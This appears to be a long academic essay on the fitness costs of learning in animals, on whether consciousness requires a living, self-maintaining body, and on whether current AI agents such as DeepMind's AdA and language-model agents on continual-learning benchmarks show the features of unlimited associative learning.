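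In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) reported that the larvae of fruit flies bred for learning competed less well for food than those of ordinary flies. The larvae did not have to learn anything to compete, so the ability to learn seems to be a disadvantage even when it isn't used. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies bred for learning had about 15 per cent shorter lives. They also found that flies bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young.

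Forming long-term memories can also reduce an animal's chances of survival. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) compared long-term memory, which requires flies to make new proteins, with a less stable kind of lasting memory that does not. Flies that had just formed long-term memories died about a fifth sooner under severe stress, such as drying out, while forming the less stable kind had no detectable effect on survival. In *To favor survival under food shortage, the brain disables costly memory*, Plaçais and Preat (2013) found that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events but can still form them about food.

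Results from other animals are less consistent. Watrobska (2026) cites a study in which honeybees survived less well after learning, and another in which bumblebees that invested more in learning reproduced just as successfully. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as other wasps, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs. But when the experimenters stopped selecting for fast learning, the wasps gradually became slower learners again, which suggests that fast learning had some small disadvantage.

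The costs and benefits also depend on where an animal lives. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants released into the wild survived longer if they had been slow to reverse a learned association. It also describes earlier work in which guppies bred for large brains had fewer young but survived better among predators. The pheasant result is relevant to UAL because quickly revising values is one of its five features. But the birds also differed in other ways, so slow reversal may not be why they survived longer. None of these experiments measured the cost of UAL as a whole.

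### What sight costs a cavefish

The Mexican tetra has one form with eyes, which lives in rivers, and several without, which live in dark caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy the river form uses for its eyes and optic tectum. In a 1-gram fish, they used 15 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. In an 8.5-gram fish, they used only 5 per cent, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the body. A young fish in a cave with little food would save a useful amount of energy by losing its eyes and tectum.

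This doesn't show that the fish lost their eyes to save energy. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few researchers have checked whether food in these caves is scarce, and that Charles Breder, who spent a lot of time observing the fish there, doubted it. Mutations that damage eyes can also spread by chance in the dark, where they do no harm. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* favours this explanation for a South American cavefish. That fish has lost its eyes but still senses its surroundings with an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of its energy. Using so much energy on one sense would be surprising if food were scarce.

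Mexican cavefish do seem to save energy in other ways. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) found that cavefish used 27 per cent less energy than river fish swimming at the same speed, because their metabolism does not speed up each day. Selection for saving energy is therefore plausible in this species, even if chance also played a part.

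Once learning stops being useful to a lineage, selection will remove it if it takes a lot of resources, and mutations may slowly damage it even if it takes few. Either way, learning will last only where it helps animals leave more offspring.

### When learning pays

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens pointed out that whether a changeable world favours learning depends on when it changes. If the best food is the same in every generation, an inborn preference is enough, and if it changes from day to day, yesterday's experience doesn't help an animal choose today's. Learning is most useful when the best food differs between generations but stays the same for most of an animal's life.

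Suppose an animal can eat red or blue berries, and only one kind is nutritious in each generation. An animal that eats the right kind all its life gains 10 units of food. One with an inborn preference for red gets 10*p* on average, where *p* is the proportion of generations in which red is best. A learner tries both early in life and then sticks with the better one. It gets 10*r* − *c* on average, where *r* is the chance that its early experience points to the right berries for the rest of its life and *c* is the loss from learning, in units of food. The table assumes *c* = 1 and compares reliable experience (*r* = 0.9) with unreliable experience (*r* = 0.6).

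| How often red is best | Inborn preference | Learner, reliable experience | Learner, unreliable experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of generations | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |

When experience is reliable, the learner and the inborn preference do equally well at 80 per cent. The learner does better below that and worse above it. When experience is unreliable, the learner never does better than an animal that always eats red, however often the berries change.

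In general, if the right choice is worth *b*, learning does better than an inborn preference when *b*(*r* − *p*) is greater than *c*. This helps to explain the barnacle, which can do little with what it learns once it has cemented itself to a rock, so *b* is small. If the right choice were worth only 2 units, a learner with reliable experience would get 0.8, while an animal with an inborn preference would get 1, even in a world so changeable that red and blue were best equally often.

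These averages slightly understate the advantage of learning, because offspring multiply from one generation to the next. Suppose every animal also gets 5 units whatever it eats, and its number of offspring is proportional to its total. If red is best in four generations out of five, the red-eaters get 15 units four times and 5 units once, which multiply to 253,125. The learners average 13 units in every generation, which multiplies to 371,293 over five generations. The red-eaters also average 13 units across the five generations, but the one bad generation leaves them with fewer descendants. The break-even point therefore rises from 80 to about 87 per cent.

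Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory on fruit flies (*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, 2009). For 30 generations, they varied how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best place to lay eggs, and how predictable the best place was from one generation to the next. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the theory predicts. Dunlap and Stephens later paired quinine with colours or smells (*Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, 2014). Where smells were reliable and colours were not, the flies evolved to learn more readily about smells and less readily about colours.

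These experiments make the theory convincing for simple learning. The second also suggests that a lineage may lose one kind of learning while keeping another that still benefits it. This matters for Birch and colleagues' prediction that the five features of UAL occur together, although learning about colours and learning about smells are not separate features.

Learning may also be harder to regain than to lose. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* describes simulated animals that had to give up feeding time to learn. Learning lasted under a wide range of conditions, but only after the modellers had given the animals a fixed learning period for the first 10,000 generations. Without this period, the time spent on learning could shrink to nothing before the animals' neural networks had evolved to use it. A parasitic lineage that returned to free living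 might face the same difficulty.

### What lost learning implies about consciousness

UAL is only a positive marker, so a barnacle that has lost it may still be conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg could argue, as they do for newborn babies, that the architecture for open-ended learning is enough for consciousness even when the learning is missing. This argument is harder to make for *Sacculina*, whose remaining ganglion seems too simple to include separate systems for memory, value and perception. Dicyemids have no neurons, so only someone who thinks consciousness doesn't require a nervous system would expect them to feel anything.

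The rival theories differ on whether an adult barnacle is conscious. Merker thinks consciousness evolved to handle the problems of moving around, so an animal fixed to a rock would have little use for it. Feinberg and Mallatt would count the barnacle as conscious, like other arthropods, although its few light receptors cannot form an image. Solms thinks feelings help an animal choose what to do when it has no rule to follow, and a barnacle may seldom face such choices. Newen and Montemayor could more easily allow it some feeling, because they think pain began as an alarm, and a barnacle still has to react to danger. Humphrey would say that barnacles have not lost sentience, because he thinks no crustacean ever had it.

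The costs of learning bear on whether consciousness is an adaptation. Mikhalevich saw no independent evidence that consciousness is costly. If the processes behind open-ended learning constitute experience, as Jablonka and Ginsburg believe, then any cost of those processes is also a cost of consciousness. If experience is a by-product, it may add no cost. The fruit fly experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the flies bred to avoid a bitter jelly needed only a simple kind of learning.

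If vertebrates and arthropods inherited UAL from a common ancestor, snails and segmented worms probably lost it. The parasites that lost their brains make such losses easier to believe. But many snails and worms still crawl about, look for food and avoid predators, and learning should help animals that live this way.

Barnacles might be the most useful of these animals to study, because the same individual explores and chooses as a larva, then stays in one place as an adult. On Merker's theory, a barnacle might be conscious for the few days or weeks when it looks for a place to settle, and not afterwards. Researchers could test whether the larva can learn about new combinations of surface and smell, and whether the adult can still learn about new combinations using its remaining senses of light and touch. If only the larva could, this would be a clear case of an animal losing open-ended learning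 when it no longer had a use for it.

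## Whether consciousness requires a living body

An adult barnacle may have lost most of its ancestors' ability to learn, but it still digests food, fights infection and repairs itself. Every living body maintains itself like this to stay alive. Some philosophers think minds grew out of this self-maintenance and continue it, a view known as life-mind continuity.

In its weak form, the view that consciousness requires a living body is a historical claim that life came first and minds evolved from it. Hardly anyone denies this, and it leaves open whether engineers could build a conscious machine. Some defenders add that only living things have values of their own, because only they need anything. Others go further and hold that metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, is part of experience itself. If so, nothing without a metabolism could feel anything, however well it learned or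 planned.

### A cell that makes itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the term "autopoietic" for a system that continually produces itself. A bacterium, for example, takes in sugar, and its enzymes break the sugar down for energy and raw materials. The bacterium uses these to make more enzymes and to repair its membrane. Without the membrane, the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

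Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts cells, which produce themselves, with factories. A car factory turns raw materials into cars but does not produce itself, and a computer does not produce itself either.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep acting in order to exist, and so it needs things. Evan Thompson developed this idea in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*. On this view, need is the source of meaning, because it makes some things good for the organism and others bad. Sugar, for example, is food only because some organisms can live on it. For a hungry bacterium, swimming towards sugar is right and swimming away is a mistake.

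Jonas thought that this kind of value already involved feeling, so that all life had an inner side. Thompson later asked why an organism could not pursue what it needs without feeling anything. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg think Jonas has no answer, because he assumed that such value must be mental. They also ask people who think all cells are conscious to explain the difference between a conscious animal and an anaesthetised one. This is a good objection, because a patient's cells go on metabolising under anaesthesia, so metabolism is not enough for ordinary consciousness, though it may still be necessary.

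### What the evolutionary theorists say about life

Jablonka and Ginsburg think a bacterium is a limited kind of subject. It has an inside and an outside, and it reacts differently to changes it causes itself than to other changes, but it has no experiences. They coined "vivaciousness" for the restless, adjustable activity that keeps living things going. In their view, consciousness is a mode of being that some living things evolved on top of this activity. Their claim about the hallmarks covers only living organisms, but they remark that learning machines are fairly easy to build, whereas sentient machines do not exist. The claim about learning machines is well supported, but nobody has a test that could confirm that no machine is sentient.

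Feinberg and Mallatt give life a larger role. They think features of all living things, such as having a body that organises itself, help to explain experience in animals with complex brains. But oak trees also have these features, which therefore cannot explain why a fish is conscious and an oak is not. Feinberg and Mallatt also don't identify a brain function that only a living thing could perform. Solms, who traces feeling to homeostasis, thinks an artificial agent could have feelings.

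### Neurons and silicon

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. One of their best-known arguments is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so she goes on talking and acting as before. Replacing one neuron seems unlikely to end her experience, and it seems odd that her experience could fade while she went on describing it in the same words. Functionalists conclude that she would still be conscious when her whole brain was silicon.

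Block replied that this argument is circular. If consciousness depends on living tissue, her experience would change during the operation, and she might not notice.

In 2016 Godfrey-Smith raised a different objection, that the chips could not really do the same job. Neurons pass signals along fixed connections, but their energy supply, the exact timing of their activity and the electric fields around them also affect what they do. Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends partly on large-scale patterns of brain activity, such as electrical rhythms, which these influences help to shape. A computer could calculate what those rhythms would be without having any such rhythms itself.

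Course notes from Sorbonne Université summarise a March 2026 essay in which Godfrey-Smith rejects the cruder view that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, yet differ in whether they are conscious. His disagreement with functionalists is therefore mostly about how much a machine would have to do to be conscious.

The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it, or a substitute for it, at an impossibly large number of places. Seth adds that neurons seem to fire some of their signals to stop harmful chemicals from their metabolism building up.

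These examples make an exact silicon copy of a brain very unlikely, but a copy may not have to be exact. People stay conscious through fevers, several cups of coffee and the loss of many neurons, so experience can survive a lot of change in the brain's details. A chip that produced no harmful chemicals would not need to protect itself from them. It would only have to send any signals that affected other cells, though nobody knows which details affect experience.

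### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth calls his view biological naturalism and defines it as the claim that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He does not require them to be carbon-based, so a silicon system might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense.

Seth starts from the idea that people experience the brain's best guesses about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body and mainly serve to keep it in working order. Seth thinks emotions are experiences of this kind, and that this is why they feel good or bad. Each neuron in the brain also has to regulate itself to stay alive. Seth therefore sees the predictions that produce experience as continuous with the chemistry that keeps cells going.

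Seth uses Friston's free energy principle to connect perception with metabolism. In perception, "free energy" is a statistical quantity that, under certain assumptions, behaves like prediction error, while in metabolism it is energy available to do work. He suggests that they may be the same thing in some physical sense, though he acknowledges that this is disputed.

Part of his evidence is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

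E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The principle connects information with energy in a laptop as much as in a brain, so it gives no reason to think that only living things can make the right kind of predictions.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a commentary on Seth's paper, welcomes biological naturalism but rejects this route to it. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den with few surprises, but he must leave it to mate. Seth had answered similar objections by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction does not keep anything the same, and that the spider's body is in good order while he stays in his den. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea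 and never find out whether the timing was right, so good timing cannot make their later sensations more predictable.

The objection weakens Seth's positive argument but does not affect what he says about neurons and silicon. The positive argument relied on prediction to connect metabolism with experience in particular, rather than with the other things brains do.

In another commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that engineers could soon build most of the properties Seth discusses into machines. Some already use the free energy principle to design artificial intelligence, and others make chips that work in continuous time, as neurons do. If a biological naturalist names one of these properties as essential, a machine may soon have it. The alternative is to keep switching to whichever property machines still lack.

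Kleiner avoids this difficulty by defining biological naturalism as the view that no single formal description fits all the systems capable of a given experience, such as pain. On this view, if engineers need a formal description to build something, they could not build a conscious machine by design. But this approach has serious drawbacks. Nobody could confirm that no such description exists, and the definition does not mention metabolism or any other feature of life.

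### A robot that has to keep its charge

Suppose a delivery robot has to keep its battery above 20 per cent. When the charge gets low, it stops work and goes to a charger. It learns which chargers are usually busy, and it will cross rough ground to reach one if the battery is nearly flat. A functionalist can say that charge matters to this robot as food matters to an animal, since the robot can do nothing without charge.

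*From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the more general reply that evolution may have built human consciousness out of self-maintenance even if some other kinds of consciousness don't require it. An artificial heart pumps blood although it is not alive. If consciousness is likewise a matter of what a system does, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious even if it had no needs. If needs turn out to be necessary, engineers can give a machine needs.

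Seth accepts that robots could have a real, non-biological form of homeostasis, but denies that this would make them autopoietic. Those who argue that metabolism matters for consciousness think such robots would lack several things.

The robot has little to lose if its battery runs flat, because someone can recharge it a month later and it will carry on as before. But tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, almost stop metabolising, and revive when they get wet. Engineers could also give the robot more to lose by storing everything it has learned in memory chips that go blank without power.

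The robot also does not make itself. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that even a machine that predicts its own future needs would depend on outside agents to build and maintain it, whereas a living thing makes and repairs its own predictive model. A bacterium uses sugar to build more of itself, but the robot's electricity only powers its motors and circuits. This difference is real, but why it should matter for feeling is less clear. A patient in intensive care can feel pain while machines do the work of her lungs and kidneys, so a body does not have to maintain itself unaided in order to feel. Her cells still maintain themselves, however, so living cells may still be necessary.

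A further objection is that the robot's goal is not its own. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an organism's drive is inherent, whereas designers impose a machine's goals on it. It adds that a data centre's energy use is not metabolism, because the hardware has no interest in whether the program survives. But a goal can come from outside and still belong to whoever has it. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd for the farmers' benefit, and the urge to herd is still the dog's own. A defender of the objection can reply that the breeders worked with needs the dog already had, which returns the argument to whether only living things can have needs.

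*From Maps to Metabolism* says hunger is a condition that "*matters* to that body". If "matters" means that the body will stop working without food, a low battery also matters to the robot. If it means that the body feels something, the sentence describes the difference between the animal and the robot but doesn't explain it.

Seth is happy to accept that metabolism may itself be a pattern of organisation at a finer scale, since life would still be what matters. A functionalist could agree, but they would still have to decide how fine the scale has to be. The delivery robot fails if the organisation has to include chemical reactions that build the system's own parts, but it partly meets the requirement if the organisation only has to include the regulation of a few vital quantities.

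### Soft robots and new organisms

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that are deliberately easy to damage. Most engineers make robots tough, which leaves the robots little need to monitor their own condition. Man and Damasio's robot would have a soft skin full of sensors, which could stretch, tear and perhaps mend itself. It would have to keep its body within safe limits, and it would evaluate its surroundings by whether they helped or hindered this. They thought such a machine might have something equivalent to feelings and would be useful for studying consciousness.

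This goes further than a battery gauge because damage would affect the robot's whole body, and different kinds of damage would call for different responses. However, the robot would not build its skin or sensors from material it took in. Someone who thinks value comes from vulnerability should take the robot seriously, but someone who thinks metabolism is part of experience should not expect it to feel anything.

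The biologist Michael Levin approaches the question by making new organisms out of living cells. Xenobots, for example, are small clusters of cells from frog embryos. According to *Wetware network-based AI*, they can move, act together and regenerate. Xenobots have no ancestors with similar bodies, so natural selection did not shape their bodies for any way of life. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that to account for such organisms, and for hybrids of living and engineered parts, we need ways of comparing minds that do not depend on what they are made of or where they came from.

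| | Regulates something it depends on | Lasting loss if it fails | Makes its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery robot | Yes | No | No |
| Delivery robot whose memory needs power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Man and Damasio's soft robot | Yes | Yes | No, apart from small repairs |
| Xenobot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Levin has suggested looking for unlimited associative learning in engineered organisms. If its five features always appeared together in them, that would be good evidence that the features share mechanisms, because the whole organisms would not have inherited the combination from a common ancestor. Ginsburg and Jablonka's claim would also apply to these organisms, since they are alive. But xenobots, which are engineered from frog cells, still have some evolutionary history because those cells are a product of frog evolution. Nor has anyone shown that xenobots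 are capable of unlimited associative learning.

Hybrids of evolved and engineered materials are harder for biological naturalists. *Diverse Intelligence*, a response to Seth, argues that they make it very unlikely that anyone can draw a convincing limit around what could be conscious. An animal with one electronic part is clearly still alive, a robot with one living cell clearly isn't, and any number of cases could fall in between. These cases make a sharp boundary implausible, but they don't make life irrelevant to consciousness, because a distinction can matter without a sharp boundary, as the one between day and night does.

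It can also be unclear which living thing is supposed to be conscious. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that theories based on a living subject already assume some account of what makes that subject an individual. Levin cites experiments in which decapitated flatworms regrew their heads, including their brains, and still remembered what they had learned. If a trained flatworm is cut in two, both halves can grow into complete worms. Autopoiesis explains how each new worm keeps itself alive, but not which of them, if either, is the original subject.

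### Evidence that could favour either side

Seth points out that everything known to be conscious is alive. The same was true of everything that could fly under its own power until people built aircraft. Seth's observation is weak evidence that consciousness requires life, because the animals known to be conscious are all related and share many other traits.

Anaesthetics may help test whether consciousness depends on metabolism. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, generate electric fields that contribute to conscious states, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes behind these fields. If an anaesthetic removed consciousness while neurons went on signalling to one another normally, the case for metabolism would be much stronger. If anaesthetics that don't affect mitochondria work just as well, Lane's proposal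 is probably wrong. The effects on metabolism and signalling are hard to separate, however, because neurons need energy to send signals, so a drug that interferes with mitochondria will usually interfere with signalling too.

Seth also describes mathematical measures of how well one can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without knowing its small-scale details. A programmer, for example, can predict what a program will do without knowing about individual electrons. Researchers could check whether the same is true of brains, for instance by trying to predict from neural activity alone whether someone will report a faint flash. If information about metabolism never improved the prediction, functionalists would have good reason to leave metabolism out of their accounts. If it often did, a machine would have to reproduce metabolism's effects, though it might not need a metabolism to do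 so.

Electronic replacements for parts of the brain would test Godfrey-Smith's objection. If engineers repeatedly failed to make a working substitute for a small patch of visual cortex because of the influences he describes, his view would become more convincing. If a substitute worked and the patient said everything looked the same, most people would take this as support for functionalism. Block could still say her experience had changed without her noticing, but this would be harder to believe if she could compare what she saw through the substitute with what she saw through the untouched cortex on the other side.

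Brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells, could help test whether consciousness requires a living body or only living tissue. They metabolise, but they usually have no body to regulate and no surroundings to act in. Convincing signs of experience in an organoid would count against Jonas's idea that meaning comes from an organism's need to act and Solms's idea that feeling evolved for choosing between needs, but not against the view that metabolism is part of experience.

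Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, describes a version of biological naturalism on which computers lack something, such as a metabolism, that they need to reach the sophistication in function or behaviour that consciousness requires. A computer that reached this sophistication would refute that version, but not the view that metabolism is part of experience itself, which allows that a machine could do everything a conscious animal does and still feel nothing.

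## Whether artificial agents already learn in this way

Engineers can turn a language model, a neural network that produces text, into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a database. Suppose such an agent answers questions for a shop whose database lists the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars. The agent reports that a 25-dollar radio costs 2,500 dollars, and someone corrects it. It could learn from the correction in three ways.

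Engineers could retrain the network on the correction, which changes its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. The lesson might then last, but one example usually makes little difference, and most agents work with fixed weights. More often, the correction stays only in the agent's context window, the text the network reads each time it produces more. The agent can use the correction at once but loses it when that text is gone. The agent can also save a note in an external memory, such as a file, and read it before later jobs. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests this last kind of learning with five series of 100 tasks. After each task, the agent gets feedback and may add to or revise its own collection of reusable instructions.

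Of the ways an artificial agent can learn, changing its weights is the most like conditioning. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn mainly through gradual adjustments that reduce their errors. The Rescorla–Wagner rule for conditioning also changes values in proportion to an error. Rothschild thinks the success of these systems supports a modest form of the old theory that learning consists of adjusting associations, but he adds that their success also depends on architectures that earlier associationists never imagined.

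UAL happens during an animal's life, and it is debatable whether a network's training corresponds to a lifetime or to evolution. If it corresponds to evolution, whatever a language model can do at the start of a task is like an inborn skill, and only what it picks up during the task counts as learning.

### An agent trained to learn

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a network's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. In meta-reinforcement learning, the network gets several attempts at each of many tasks, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. A network that uses its memory well gets more reward, so training favours weights that make it explore a new task, remember what worked and do it again. Engineers can then stop changing the weights, and the network will still improve at tasks it was not trained on.

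DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team did this on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, moves around a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects, where some rules may be hidden. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA has to discover such rules and use them to reach a goal, in attempts that last 10 to 40 seconds.

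The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not met in training, and it improved with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported a lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA failed at one task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA can therefore learn about a vast number of situations, but only if they are fairly similar to those it trained on.

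### Learning on the job

More recent tests use language models. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents series of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and questions about an unfamiliar database. It measures how much each agent benefits from experience by comparing its scores with those it gets when it starts each problem afresh. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent.

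The highest gain, 25.4 per cent, came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that kept the whole history of its work in the context window. The table compares this method with one in which the model keeps its own notes.

| Model | Gain with the whole history | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

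Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than special memory systems, but their results are less clear. Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the history, and GPT-5.4 gained about as much (20.2 per cent) from a program that automatically selects things to remember as it did from keeping the history. The estimates are also uncertain by up to about nine percentage points either way.

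The best system clearly learned to forecast sales and track radio transmitters. It learned very little about its poker opponents or an unfamiliar codebase, or from a series of medical studies. Asawa and colleagues tested models released by April 2026 and no methods that change a model's weights, so newer models or other methods may do better.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on realistic professional tasks with five levels, each of which an agent must pass to reach the next. Across 17 combinations of models and supporting software, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. These last two figures do not show whether it learned from one level to the next, because a system that learned nothing but had a steady 75 per cent chance of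 passing each level it reached would clear about 46 per cent of the levels and finish about 24 per cent of the tasks.

### The five features in machines

Compound stimuli are the easiest of the five for machines. A tiny network can solve negative patterning, and AdA can learn by trial and error which objects to bring together and which combinations lead to a dead end.

Machines can also learn about novel stimuli, within limits. AdA was tested on new arrangements of familiar kinds of object. In Asawa and colleagues' test, agents had to work out what arbitrary database labels meant, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified. A coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 43.6 per cent of the possible gain on this task.

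Second-order conditioning is routine in reinforcement learning, at least while the weights are changing. Many programs update the value of a situation using the value of whatever comes next:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

Suppose a bell has a value of 0.8 because food usually follows it. A light with a value of 0 then comes on just before the bell, and no food arrives. With a learning rate of 0.5, the light's value rises to 0.4, even though food has never followed the light. AdA's training used a more elaborate version of this method.

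It is harder to say whether agents can do this once their weights are fixed, because neither DeepMind nor Asawa and colleagues tested them the way psychologists test rats. A language model can infer that a dog might fear the vet's van, but it may be relying on what people have written about dogs and vets. A fair test would use arbitrary signals whose values the model could learn only from experience.

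Trace conditioning is easy for many artificial agents, but it may show only that they can store information, whereas in animals, learning across a gap is evidence of an ability to integrate information over time. A rabbit has to keep some trace of a tone active after the tone has stopped. In a language model, the earlier text is still in the context window, so the model can refer back to it. AdA can also directly access past activity stored in its network, with a memory of about four minutes in its main experiments.

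Flexible values are a weak point. Halfway through the database task, the experimenters renamed the tables and changed the format of some columns, which made part of what the agents had learned false. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. This is a failure to revise beliefs about facts, and revising a value may be a different ability. AdA can switch to a new goal immediately, but only because the experimenters supply the goal as part of its input. To test for the flexible values seen in rats, experimenters would have to let an agent discover that something it had learned to seek was no longer worth having.

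Agents are also poor at retaining what they learn. AdA's memory is wiped after each series of attempts at a task, whereas a dog that has learned to fear the vet still fears the vet the next day. Some of the language-model systems adapted well while conditions stayed the same but carried almost nothing over when conditions changed. No system in these experiments demonstrated all five features together, let alone built up such learning over a long period.

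### What general learning requires

Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, described the lack of domain-general learning in artificial intelligence as a major obstacle to building conscious robots. They argued that a machine capable of such learning would need the architecture behind UAL, high sensitivity to its surroundings, and an ultimate value, such as self-preservation, that gives all its behaviour and learning a common context. They suggested that the machine might also have to be made of soft materials and develop its body and behaviour together.

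AdA is consistent with the claim about architecture, and may even support it. Its network combines what the agent sees with its goal, its last action and its last reward. A central memory network processes the result and sends signals to one part that estimates value and another that selects actions. This resembles the central association unit that Birch and colleagues proposed. The architecture also mattered to AdA's success, because the agent failed to adapt when the team used a simpler memory network that could not search its stored activity for relevant items. However, Birch and colleagues' units all have two-way connections to the centre, whereas AdA's value estimates do not seem to return to its central network.

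The claim about self-persistence has less support. DeepMind rewarded AdA for reaching goals rather than for staying in existence, and the language-model agents improved in several unrelated fields without having to sustain themselves. All of them ran on ordinary computer chips. A fair amount of general learning therefore requires neither self-persistence as an ultimate value nor soft materials.

Bronfman and colleagues could reasonably reply, for now, that this is not yet domain-general learning in their sense, because the agents retain so little. But if a machine with no stake in its own survival learned in all five ways and retained what it learned for months, they would have to give up the requirement or explain why such learning still did not qualify.

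In a different theory, how a machine learns matters more than how widely it learns. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (Aksyuk, 2023) proposes that access consciousness arises when a system quickly binds unexpected perceptions into a new unit. For instance, someone who suddenly notices a loud red car on the left forms a representation of that particular car. If the representation proves useful again, it becomes a permanent part of the person's model of the world; otherwise it fades.

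Aksyuk wrote that artificial systems could not yet learn quickly from limited data during use. Language models and AdA now do so to some extent, but their weights stay fixed, so they add nothing permanent to the network. They meet the speed requirement, but it is unclear whether they have the mechanism that produces consciousness in Aksyuk's theory.

### Learning that depends on living designers

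Even if a machine had UAL, Birch and colleagues would not conclude that it was conscious, because they accept that people might one day design machines that learn in this open-ended way but lack the hallmarks of consciousness. They treat such machines like viruses, which depend on living hosts. A computer virus is an even clearer case of this dependence, since it copies a long string of digits that could vary without limit, but it can do so only because a person wrote it.

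Birch and colleagues claim that UAL could not have appeared in a world where no conscious animal had ever evolved. Nobody designed fish, so if a fish has UAL, it or its ancestors must have evolved the hallmarks of consciousness. If a robot has UAL, the claim implies only that something conscious existed at some point, and the robot's designers meet that condition. UAL therefore cannot show whether the robot is conscious too.

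This keeps the marker usable for dating the origin of consciousness in animals. But it is no argument against conscious machines, because something can depend on living designers and still have the property in question. If chemists built a bacterium from simple ingredients, its heredity would result from their work, but it would still be alive. To judge whether a machine is conscious, researchers would have to look for the hallmarks themselves, but Birch and colleagues do not claim that these are sufficient outside living organisms.

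A machine with UAL and none of the hallmarks would also be a problem for the theory as applied to animals. It would show that the learning does not require the hallmarks in principle, so Birch and colleagues would have to explain why evolution could not have produced it without them. They might say that no brain can keep a record of everything it has sensed, the way a context window does for a while, so animals had to evolve attention and a shared workspace instead. This is plausible, but the claim about the limits of nervous systems needs its own evidence.

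### Lists of indicators

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts that the theory can be extended to machines without much more research. He points out that nobody has said exactly which kinds of binding, accessibility or flexibility matter. Very simple programs may meet loose versions of many theories' requirements, but hardly anyone thinks these programs are conscious. The evidence for the theories also comes from animals, which are built very differently from computers.

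He works from the earlier version of the theory, which held that a machine lacking even one of the hallmarks could not be conscious. The later version no longer treats the hallmarks as necessary, so a machine that lacks one might still be conscious. The theory has therefore become less useful for showing that a machine is not conscious, and it gives no clear way to show that one is.

The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their collaborators collect indicator properties that various theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, and check how many of them a system has. Schwitzgebel thinks this can at least identify better and worse candidates, but he says it could be reasonable to give a system with every property on a long list, including UAL, much less than a 50 per cent chance of being conscious.

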